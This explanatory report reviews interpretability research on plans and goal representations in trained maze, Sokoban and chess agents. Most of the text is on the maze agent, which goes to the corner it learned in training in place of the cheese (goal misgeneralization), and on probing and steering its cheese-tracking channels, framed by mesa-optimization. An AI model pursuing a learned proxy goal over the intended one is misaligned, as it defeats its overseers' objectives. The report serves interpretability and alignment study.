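# Internal planning and goal representations in trained maze, Sokoban and chess agents

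## What would count as a plan or a goal inside a trained network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which numbers a trained neural network computes on the way to an output, and how those numbers lead to it. Games are convenient for this work because researchers know the rules, see every move and can often work out which move was best. Researchers have closely studied three game-playing networks, looking for plans or goals in each: an agent trained to find cheese in mazes, an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the chess network of Leela Chess Zero.

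Success at a game does not show that a network contains a plan or a goal. An agent that reliably reaches a target may represent that target internally and work out a route to it, or it may only have learned many good reactions to what it sees, without representing the target as such. The two kinds of agent can make the same moves in familiar positions, but the difference matters in unfamiliar ones. An agent that represents a target can keep pursuing it skilfully there, even if training has given it the wrong target. Researchers call this skilful pursuit of the wrong target goal misgeneralization.

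Observing more of an agent's behaviour gives only limited help in identifying its goal. An agent that walks away from a prize may be pursuing something else, or may be wrong about where the prize is. The literature review in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two further problems. Behavioural measures work less well when goals are coarse or underspecified, and it has been proved that differences between an agent's internal model of the world and the world itself limit what an observer can infer about its goals. These problems are why researchers are interested in examining the network's internals.

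### Policy networks, reward and activations

A policy network is a neural network that takes the current state of a game and outputs a probability for each possible action, for instance 0.8 for a step right, 0.15 for a step up and 0.05 for all other actions combined. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, stay fixed after training, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. A representation of where the target is in the current game, or of a plan for the current position, therefore has to be among the activations. In a convolutional network, a type common in image processing, the activations form grids laid out like the game board, called channels. A high value in the upper left corner of a channel usually relates to the upper left corner of the board.

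In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the game returns a new state and a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher total reward more likely. Many agents also learn a value function alongside the policy, which estimates how much future reward, or how good a result, will follow from a state or an action.

In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent gets no simulator of its environment and no built-in search procedure. MuZero, by contrast, runs a hand-written tree search over a model of its environment, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of an agent that plans by design. If a model-free agent plans, it learned to do so in training. For a similar reason, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur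 and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network without the search program that normally surrounds it.

As Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, reinforcement learning usually represents an agent's goal by its reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each experience. The reward function describes the task, not the network. Reward changes the weights during training and is no longer used afterwards. Whatever steers the trained agent is in its weights and activations, and it may correspond to the reward or to something that only correlated with the reward during training.

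### What probes, patching, ablation and steering can prove

Researchers have four main tools for finding out what activations represent and what they do.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. Researchers record the activations on thousands of positions, label each position (say, "exit to the left" or "exit to the right"), and fit the classifier to predict the label. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label, using learned weights, and picks the label with the highest sum. If the probe does well on positions that were not used to fit it, the activations contain the information in an easily accessible form.

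On its own, a probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property. The information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. A flexible enough probe can also compute the answer itself from information that the network never combined, or even fit noise. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent either, since it may be there in a form too complicated for that probe to decode.

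Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviewed these shortcomings for language networks, and researchers have developed controls for some of them. One control is to train the same probe on random labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned rather than from what the network represents. Another control is to train the probe on the raw input, as Bush and colleagues did, to see how much the network's processing has added. Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of the network with random weights. These controls help test whether the information is present in the network, but testing whether the network depends on it requires interfering with the computation.

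In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies chosen activations from one run into the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Suppose a network moves left with probability 0.1 on one input and 0.9 on another, and copying a single channel from the second run into the first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7. The patch recovers 0.6 of the 0.8 difference, or 75%, so the channel carries something the choice depends on.

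If the two inputs differ in many ways, a changed output is weak evidence about which difference the copied activations carry. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of chess positions that differ in one small detail with a large effect on the best move. A second comparison can narrow the interpretation further. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used a version of patching they call resampling, and also copied activations from inputs that share the studied property with the original. If the activations carry that property and nothing else important, copying them should not change the network's behaviour.

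Ablation means setting an activation, a weight or an attention entry to zero and measuring the effect on performance. (An attention entry is a number that governs how much information flows from one position to another in a transformer, the type of network that Leela uses.) If an agent solves 80 of 100 puzzles when intact and 20 after the ablation, it has lost three quarters of its performance, and the ablated part was in that sense necessary. But ablation can overstate a part's importance, because the part may never be zero in normal operation and any severe disruption might cause similar damage. It can also understate a part's importance, because performance may hold up if the network has a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same result. Barez and colleagues say explicitly that unchanged behaviour after some information is removed does not establish that the network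 was not using it.

Careful experiments limit the first problem. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a study of the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) zeroed only what a channel had carried over from earlier, then let the network recompute the channel from the current observation. This kept the activations closer to those that occur in training. The researchers also ablated an equal number of channels from a different group for comparison, since removing many channels is likely to do more harm than removing few.

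Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding to its activations or overwriting them, without retraining. In the simplest form, the researcher takes a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds the result to those activations while the network runs. The list often comes from a probe's learned constants, or from the average difference between the activations in two kinds of situation. If adding the list for "exit to the left" makes the agent go left, and adding a random list of the same size does not, then that direction in the activations influences behaviour.

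Steering is the most striking of the four tools to watch, but its results are easy to overinterpret. According to Barez and colleagues, an edit can affect several represented properties at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a pathway the network does not ordinarily use. Successful steering shows that the edited activations can influence behaviour, but not how the network normally produces it. The evidence for an ordinary mechanism is weaker if the edit uses a value several times larger than any that occurs naturally.

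### Plans, look-ahead and search

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. On their account, an agent plans if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence what it does.

A plan is an internal representation of a sequence of future actions that influences the action taken now. Planning, in the sense of Bush and colleagues, also requires evaluation. If a network forecasts its own next ten moves to estimate its final score but picks every move by reflex, the forecast is not a plan, because it doesn't influence the moves. A chess player who plays a memorised opening without thought does have a plan, because the stored sequence guides the moves. But the player isn't planning, since they don't evaluate the sequence during the game.

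The account is close to older ones. In classical artificial intelligence, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state. In neuroscience, it is the selection of actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Reinforcement learning normally adds that the agent must consult an explicit model of its world. Bush and colleagues drop only this requirement, because a model-free agent could never meet it, and ask instead that the agent predict consequences in some way. This seems the right relaxation, but it makes a lot depend on the middle condition. When a probe shows a plan improving from one moment to the next, the agent may have detected a flaw and revised the plan, or the network may merely be settling, step by step, into a pattern that training made stable. To tell the two apart, one has to find the part of the network that predicts consequences,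 or at least show that the revision depends on predicted consequences.

Following the three conditions, they first use probes to look for concepts that would be useful in planning, then examine how the decoded plans form and change, and finally edit the plans to see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. A strength of this procedure is that it can give a negative result. When they tested the hypothesis that the Sokoban agent stores a simple list (the action one step from now, the action two steps from now, and so on), the probes did only a little better than probes on the raw observation, so they rejected it.

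Chess requires two narrower terms, look-ahead and search. Look-ahead means using information about future moves to choose the present one. It may follow a single line of play, such as giving up a piece that the opponent must take and then delivering mate. Search is look-ahead that generates several possible futures and compares them. Jenner and colleagues make this distinction and say they tested only for look-ahead along a single line. A network could look ahead without searching if it learned to identify the most promising continuation immediately and check only that one.

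### Objectives inside the network

A plan normally has a goal, but whether the network represents that goal separately is another question. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to pose this question precisely. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Training is itself a process of this kind, since it searches through possible weights. When the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta") and calls its objective the mesa-objective.

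Whether a network fits this definition depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very effectively but runs no search and represents no objective. The optimizer was the person who designed it. One can always invent an objective that fits what a system does, which they call the behavioural objective. For the cap, it would amount to "behave like a bottle cap", which predicts nothing new.

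Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and that there are competing definitions. One starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which allows ascribing goals to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. Hubinger's paper deliberately defines optimization by its internal mechanism, which suits people who can inspect a system's internals.

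For the three game-playing networks, though, the definition combines a search and a represented objective, which may occur separately. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. A household thermostat shows how an objective can exist without search. It has no plan and compares no options, but the temperature on its dial specifies a situation to bring about, and this setting is separate from the switch and boiler that produce the heat. Turning the dial from 18 to 21 degrees gives the same machinery a different goal, which it achieves just as well.

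The setting on the dial is an explicit outcome target, meaning an internal specification of a situation to be reached that is used to select actions or plans and is separate from the machinery that finds them. The notion depends on this separation. Abel and Ho make the related point that goals in animals and people combine flexibly with new knowledge about the world, whereas habits do not. Psychologists test for this difference by moving the water in a maze that a rat has learned. They take the rat's behaviour as evidence of a goal if it soon stops going to the old place, and of habit if it keeps running the old route.

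### Five tests for an explicit outcome target

The definition suggests five things to look for.

1. Reading: a probe can read the target from the activations better than from the raw input.
2. Editing: a change to this representation changes what the agent does.
3. Retargeting: a change to this representation alone sends the agent competently to new targets.
4. Comparison: the network compares alternative actions or plans by whether they reach the target.
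5. Separation: the agent follows the outcome when the outcome and its usual cues come apart.

The reading test is the weakest. It needs the comparison with the raw input because the input often already shows the target. If the network receives a picture of the whole maze, a probe on the picture can find the exit too, so a successful probe on the activations may show only that the network passes the picture along. The test gives stronger evidence when the network has to work out the target, such as which of several possible destinations the agent will go to.

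The editing test checks for cause and effect, but many things inside a network besides plans and goals will pass it. Damaging the network changes its behaviour, and so does editing a stored reaction or the next move itself.

Retargeting is a stricter test. In its definition, "alone" means that the researcher changes only the supposed target and leaves the network to find the new route. "Competently" means that the agent reaches the new place by a sensible path from wherever it starts, including places off its usual routes. A network that passes has machinery that takes the target as an input. Passing doesn't show that the agent's goal has changed, however, because an agent with the same goal as before will also walk to the new location if its internal record of the prize's location changes.

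The comparison test requires researchers to find the alternatives inside the network, find the number that ranks them, and show that the ranking depends on the target. This test is the most demanding of the five and comes closest to the definition of a mesa-optimizer.

An example from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates the separation test. An agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent has to head for either the door or a red object. Its choice shows which target it is pursuing, a question the other four tests can leave open.

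Passing one of these tests is more informative than failing it, because a network that fails may still represent a target. It may hold the target in several copies, so that editing one has no effect, or in a form that no linear probe can read. Results can also be partial. For example, retargeting may work for half the squares in a maze and fail for the rest.

### A corridor with five squares

A toy case shows how the tests distinguish networks that behave identically. A corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A lamp shines over one square, and the coin that earns the reward is always under the lamp. The network receives two numbers, the agent's square and the lamp's square, so there are 25 possible inputs. The agent can step left, step right or stay. Three networks have learned the task perfectly, moving the agent towards the lamp on every input, or keeping it still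 if it is already there. Each network also has an activation, T, equal to the number of the lamp's square.

The first network is a table of 25 reactions of the form "agent on 3, lamp on 4: step right". Its T affects only the value estimate, not the choice of move. The estimate is 1 minus 0.1 for each remaining step.

The second network holds a map of how far each square is from the target. It computes each distance as the difference between the square's number and T. When T is 4, the map is 3, 2, 1, 0, 1. The agent then moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest value, or stays put if its own square's value is lowest.

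The third is a planner. It generates three routes (keep going left, keep going right, stay put), predicts the squares each route will pass through, counts the steps until the route reaches T, and takes the first move of the route with the lowest count. With the agent on 3 and T at 4, only the rightward route reaches T, after one step.

A probe finds T with perfect accuracy in all three networks. It would also find the lamp's square with perfect accuracy in the raw input, so none of the networks passes the reading test. This world is too simple for the test to detect anything. The probe also gives the same result for the network that doesn't use T to choose its moves, because a probe can show that a network contains information but not that the network uses it.

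If the lamp stays on square 4, the agent is on square 3, and T is overwritten with 1, the table of reactions still produces a step to the right for "agent on 3, lamp on 4". Only its value estimate changes, from 0.9 to 0.8. The distance network's map now reads 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The agent's own square has a 2, the square on its left a 1 and the square on its right a 3, so the agent steps left. The planner also steps left, because the leftward route now reaches T after two steps and the rightward route never does. If the edit stays in place, the distance network and the planner both end up on square 1 from all five starting squares.

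A researcher can also edit the table of reactions, by changing an entry instead of T. Suppose the researcher replaces "right" with "left" in the entry for agent on 3 and lamp on 4. Behaviour changes, so the entry passes the editing test. But an agent that starts on square 1 now walks to 2, then to 3, then back to 2, and so on forever. To send it reliably to square 1 while the lamp stays on 4, the researcher has to rewrite four of the five entries for that lamp position. The ability to reach square 1 then comes from the researcher, and the network only stores it. In the other two networks, changing one number is enough.

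The distance network and the planner both have an explicit outcome target and respond to the edit in the same way, but they behave differently when the corridor changes. Suppose a new door joins square 1 to square 5, with the agent on 1 and the lamp on 5. If the planner's prediction of moves takes the door into account, its leftward route now reaches the lamp in one step, and it goes left. The distance network still subtracts 1 from 5, gets 4, and sends the agent the long way round. The two also differ internally, because only the planner predicts the result of each route. If a researcher leaves T alone but overwrites the predicted result of the planner's rightward route so that it no longer reaches the target, the agent abandons that route.

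| Network | First move from square 3 when T changes from 4 to 1 | Final square, from any start | Route from 1 to a lamp on 5 with the door open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table of reactions | right | 4 | right, four steps |
| Map of distances | left | 1 | right, four steps |
| Planner | left | 1 | left, one step |

The planner passes the comparison test and is a very small mesa-optimizer. The distance network is a borderline case. It ranks alternatives, but only the next squares, and it scores them with a fixed formula for closeness rather than by predicting whether they lead anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues' definition, taken literally, may cover it because the network picks the best of three outputs by an explicit score, though most people would hesitate to call that a search.

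A network could also plan without having an explicit outcome target in the sense defined above. It might build routes several steps long, drop the ones that run into walls, and follow the one that remains, while its tendency to head for the lamp is spread over many weights, with no T that one could edit. Planning and an explicit target can therefore each exist without the other, so evidence of planning is not enough to show that a network has a target.

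The remaining test is to separate the coin from the lamp. When we move the coin to square 1 and leave the lamp on 4, all three agents walk to the lamp. For the two networks that steer by T, this shows that T represents the lamp's square, not the coin's. Nothing in training could have shown this, because the lamp and coin were on the same square in all 25 inputs.

### The board and its image

All of this still leaves unclear whether the planner's target is a situation in the corridor or the input that the situation produces. When its agent stands under the lamp on square 4, the network's input consists of two equal numbers. Each of the 25 possible situations produces a different input, so an agent whose target is to be under the lamp will always act the same way as one whose target is to receive two equal numbers.

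The same holds for any game, such as Sokoban, where the input contains the complete state. A network that seeks to have every box on a goal square would play identically to one that seeks an input showing every box on a goal square. Falsifying the input does little to distinguish them. If the display shows the agent under the lamp when it is really on square 2, an agent that seeks that input will stay because it has it, and an agent that seeks to be under the lamp will stay because it has no evidence that it is elsewhere. To tell them apart, we would need an agent that could alter the display without altering the board, and that understood its action would do this. No move in a maze, a Sokoban level or a chess game changes the display alone.

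When an agent sees only part of the world, it is easier to test whether its goal concerns the world or its observations. Abel and Ho discuss formal work on agents that receive only a stream of observations, where any goal must show in how the agent steers that stream. Such an agent might have a goal about things it can't see, and an experimenter could change those things while the observations stayed the same for a time. In the three games, the experimenter can't change the board without changing the observations, so a target found in one of these networks could concern the board or the picture of it.

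## What does the maze agent pursue when the cheese is moved?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the maze agent for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that first demonstrated goal misgeneralization by experiment. They used the Maze game from Procgen, a set of simple video games with automatically generated levels. The agent, drawn as a mouse, starts in the bottom left corner and has to find a piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares.

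In the original game the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, then tested it with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Training had not favoured the cheese over the corner, because the two were always on the same square.

Mini and colleagues describe a set of 15 networks, numbered by a value n from 1 to 15, that differ in how far the cheese could be from the top right corner during training. For network n, the cheese was on a random free square within the top right n×n squares. Each network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Its input is a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze, and its output is a probability for each of the four moves and for staying put. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. Training used Proximal Policy Optimization,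 a standard model-free algorithm, for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. The agent received a reward of +10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode.

Training with the cheese placed in a 5×5 region did not stop the agent from seeking the corner, even though an agent that walks to the corner and stops there will often miss the cheese. Langosco and colleagues found, somewhat to their surprise, that agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. The networks with n=1 and n=2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5×5 squares at all. Even the n=15 network sometimes headed for the upper right instead of the cheese.

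Mini and colleagues mainly studied the n=5 network. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, in others it goes to the top right corner, and in a few it stops short of the corner without reaching the cheese. Its success depends heavily on where the cheese is. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a separate study of the same network, the agent reached cheese in the bottom right corner in 40% of 1,000 15×15 mazes, but very rarely in 25×25 mazes.

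### The decision square

If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, an agent that reaches it may have been heading for the cheese or the corner, and this can distort results considerably. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) put an invisible object into small mazes and found that an agent heading elsewhere stepped on it about 20% of the time.

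Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept only those with a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top right corner. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in its training region, the area where it was placed during training. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. To do so it had to leave the route to the corner, so the cheese clearly attracts the agent even outside the training region.

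They then tried to predict the outcome of each run from the layout of the maze, using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Of 11 candidate features, six did better individually than always guessing "cheese", and three held up in further checks:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
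- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent is less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances grows. Together they predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner only | 77.3% |
| Steps and straight line to cheese, without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
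| All three | 82.4% |
| All except steps to cheese | 81.9% |
| All except straight line to cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most for predicting whether the agent goes for the cheese. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, while leaving out either distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers it by less than one, because these two distances provide much of the same information. The agent is more likely to go for the cheese the more a new maze resembles its training mazes, in which the cheese was always near the corner and any fork between the cheese and the corner was almost always close to both.

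### Does straight-line distance really matter?

The most surprising of the three features is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The agent can't walk through walls, so this distance doesn't affect how soon it can collect the reward. Training favoured shorter routes only slightly. Langosco and colleagues discounted future reward by 0.1% per step, so a cheese 40 steps further away was worth about 4% less. An agent that simply maximized this reward would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues nevertheless report that straight-line distance helps predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps. They conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it.

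When an earlier version of the statistics appeared online, a reader, Dan Braun, warned of multicollinearity. When two features rise and fall together, it is hard to tell from a regression which one matters, and one of them may even get the wrong sign. Researchers usually measure this problem with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict, and they treat anything above 4 as a warning sign. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which alone gives a factor of 1/(1 − 0.785), or about 4.65. This makes the standard error of each coefficient more than twice what it would be if the features were unrelated.

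Peli Grietzer, who ran the statistics, replied with a reanalysis, *Behavioral statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023). Grietzer refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and on 200 random subsets of the features to check whether any coefficients changed sign. A fourth feature from the earlier version, the distance from the decision square to the corner region, turned out to be a statistical artefact. The coefficients for both distances to the cheese stayed negative in every refit.

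This support is weaker than it sounds, because the refits reused the same runs. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, which was a better test, dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese did not reduce accuracy. The other networks don't give much support either. The coefficients for steps to the cheese and for the cheese's distance from the corner are negative in all 13 networks from n=3 to n=15. But the coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese is zero in three of them and positive in one, though each regression used only about 550 mazes.

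Editing mazes by hand gave clearer evidence about the effect of the number of steps to the cheese. When the researchers lengthened the route without changing any straight-line distances, the probability of a first move towards the cheese reliably fell. Measuring the first move also removes a possible confound. The agent picks its moves at random according to their probabilities, so a longer route gives it more chances to stray, and it might reach distant cheese less often even if it set out for it just as often. Edits that changed the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

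Grietzer was confident that the number of steps and the cheese's distance from the corner mattered, but only weakly convinced that the straight-line distance to the cheese did. That seems right, and it means the later paper's main text states its conclusion about visual closeness too strongly.

### One goal or several?

Mini and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one prevails. They argue that if features of the maze predict where the agent goes, the choice isn't random. This fits shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a set of learned heuristics, or "shards", whose influence on each decision varies with the situation. On this account, a cheese shard and a corner shard compete at the decision square, and the cheese shard is stronger when the cheese is close to that square and to the corner.

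Predictability alone doesn't show that the agent has several goals, because an agent with a single, slightly complicated goal would also be predictable. Grietzer describes one such agent that could produce both of the well-supported effects. It gains some value on every turn, more of it the closer it is to the top right, and a constant amount for sharing a square with the cheese. It also discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would prefer cheese that it can reach quickly, and cheese near the corner, where staying on the cheese means giving up little of the value it gets from being near the top right. Grietzer doubts that a goal like this would predict the maze agent's choices in detail, but thinks it deserves a fair test.

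The researchers also conclude that the network learned several goals, which do not all maximize reward individually. They oppose the view that training selects the policies that earn the most reward, with the other tendencies of the network and the algorithm only breaking ties. That view could explain the n=1 agent, for which the corner and the cheese earned the same reward. But with n=5, always going to the cheese earns full reward and simply going to the corner does not, so they argue that training should have produced a pure cheese-seeker if the view were right.

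One critic questioned whether anyone holds the view under attack. Taken literally, the view implies that training would nearly always produce a network that had memorized its mazes, and the critic had never seen anyone predict that. The argument against the view also has a problem. The n=5 network reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, so its policy earned close to the maximum reward. A rule such as "head for the upper right and turn towards the cheese once it is near" would do equally well in training but leave distant cheese uneaten in new mazes. The result counts against describing the agent by a single destination that maximizes reward, but it doesn't show that training produced a policy that earned less.

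### Would another agent do the same?

In the discussion under Grietzer's post, a reader suggested that the network was too weak to reveal much about more capable agents. The reader proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes. This algorithm learns a model of its environment and uses the model's internal state as input to its policy, but does no tree search when it acts. The reader offered even odds that it would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. The researchers replied that a result above 90% would be somewhat surprising and one above 99% very surprising. They added that a network with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned the training task, so the original network was not too small for that task. Nobody in the exchange reported running the experiment.

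Changing which mazes an agent trains on can reduce goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied agents in grid worlds, including a maze whose cheese is usually in one corner. Agents misgeneralized when trained on a fixed mix of levels, few of which separated the cheese from the corner. The paper compared this with methods that keep selecting levels on which the agent's regret is high, meaning that its return is far below the best possible. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods give it more of those levels. Agents trained this way misgeneralized less, though some still did. But the methods need access to mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so we can't infer from these results whether DreamerV3, trained only on the n=5 mazes, would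 learn to seek the cheese everywhere.

The random seed can also matter. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of another maze task from Langosco and colleagues, in which the agent learns to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, some trained agents preferred the line and others the gem, although only the seed differed between training runs. This calls for caution about the n=5 network, which came from a single run. However, one of the maze researchers retrained networks with the same architecture, and they behaved similarly.

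Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents' preferences between objects were more consistent than the picture of competing shards might suggest. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, most of them on two objects in succession, and then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, with 89.73% accuracy on pairs not used to fit the scores. But each preference was measured over 100 episodes, which largely averaged out the effects of distance and layout. An agent could therefore rank objects consistently overall and still switch between them from one maze to the next.

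They also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. This supports a guess in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* about why the n=5 agent seeks the corner. The agent may have first learned to head for the corner, then learned to find the cheese, and training may have ended before it lost the first habit.

### What behaviour leaves undecided

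Moving the cheese tests whether the agent pursues the cheese itself or the place where the cheese used to be, and the agent sometimes goes to one and sometimes to the other. Its choice at the decision square, where the paths to the two places split, can't show whether its priorities stay the same as it moves through a maze. To address that question, Grietzer points to plots of the agent's action probabilities at every square.

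A complete record of the agent's moves would still leave several explanations open. The network might work out where the corner is from the image, or it might just tend to move up and right. When the agent passes up the cheese, the network may have registered the cheese's location but been drawn more strongly elsewhere, or the location may have had little effect on the later layers. Mini and colleagues had found channels that track the cheese, so they could investigate this by editing activations.

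## Where does the maze network encode the cheese, and how well can that signal be edited?

Mini and colleagues edited the cheese signal about halfway through the n=5 network, after eight of its fifteen convolutional layers. By then the network has turned the 64×64 image into 128 channels of 16×16 values, or 32,768 activations. In the largest mazes, which have 25×25 squares, each value in a channel corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide.

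Grietzer found the first cheese-tracking channel, channel 55, by looking through the channels that change when cheese appears in a maze. Its values were positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere, and when the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. Mini and colleagues reported in an online post, before their paper came out, that setting the whole channel to zero made the agent slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese in dozens of mazes, with no other visible effects. They inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven that follow the cheese.

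Choosing channels by eye is crude and could easily miss channels that encode the cheese's position less visibly. However, a later study of the same network, *Exploring shard-like behavior*, supports the choice of layer. It trained probes to detect whether a 15×15 maze without inner walls contained cheese, and limited how many activations each probe could use. The probe needed more than 100 activations after the network's first residual block (a pair of convolutional layers that adds its output to its input), more than 50 after the second, and only one at the layer with the eleven channels. This shows that the presence of cheese is easy to read by this layer, but the probes were not required to locate the cheese.

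### Swapping in activations from another maze

Mini and colleagues started with the hypothesis that the eleven channels depend only on the cheese's position in the image. They tested this by resampling, which means overwriting the channels with their values from a second maze. If the hypothesis is right, the agent's behaviour should not change when the second maze has different walls but its cheese is in the same place. When the second maze's cheese is elsewhere, the agent should act as if its own cheese had moved there.

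Mini and colleagues did this in 200 mazes. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

Even if the hypothesis were exactly right, the 40% would be well below 100%, because the agent often passes up real cheese and cheese in a new place may lie down the same branch as before. The 11% is harder to explain, because the hypothesis predicts zero. As the researchers acknowledge, the channels must also carry other information that affects the agent's choice.

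A second measurement supports the hypothesis less well. In 30 mazes, the researchers calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over every free square. They compared the cheese channels with eleven other channels picked at random. This time the second maze either had its cheese in the same place or was chosen at random.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
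| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters when the cheese channels are resampled, but hardly matters when random channels are. However, resampling the cheese channels has 70% of its full effect even when the cheese stays put, and that is still a larger effect than resampling random channels has. The researchers suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. They also point out that the average doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares. This second point seems right, because most squares in a maze are corridors, where the position of the cheese matters little. The result at decision squares is therefore the better test. Even so, the channels don't encode only the position of the cheese.

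### Moving the agent with one number

If the positive patch in channel 55 attracts the agent, a positive value elsewhere in the channel should attract it there. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5 each time the network ran and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. In many mazes, the agent then headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit specified only a location, and the network found a route there through the maze. The other ten channels still tracked the real cheese, but this conflict didn't ruin the agent's navigation.

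Making the same kind of edit to channel 88 had almost the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze.

The team describes +5.5 as large and tuned it by hand on one maze, so the edit is weaker evidence than resampling about how the network normally works. Unlike resampling, though, it shows that changing one number in one channel can be enough to redirect the agent.

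To measure how well such edits work, the researchers defined the normalized path probability. Only one direct path leads from the start to any target square. If that path has t steps, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct move aᵢ at square sᵢ, the score is

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. Suppose the target is three steps away and the network gives the correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product, 0.216, is the chance that the agent walks straight to the target. The score is the cube root of that product, 0.6. Taking the root makes near and distant targets comparable, since an agent that gives every correct move a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 whether the path has 3 steps or 30.

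This score can be much higher than the agent's chance of walking straight to the target. On a ten-step path, for example, the agent might make nine of the correct moves with probability 0.99 but take the correct turn at the one fork with probability 0.01. It would then walk straight to the target less than 1% of the time, yet its score would be 0.63. The score also doesn't require the agent to stop at the target, so a square that the agent passes on its way to the corner can score very well.

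With the cheese removed from the maze, the researchers targeted every free square in turn. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. If the agent took each correct step with exactly these probabilities, it would walk straight to a target ten steps away 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. Editing all eleven channels therefore works better than editing channel 55 alone, even though each edit is much smaller.

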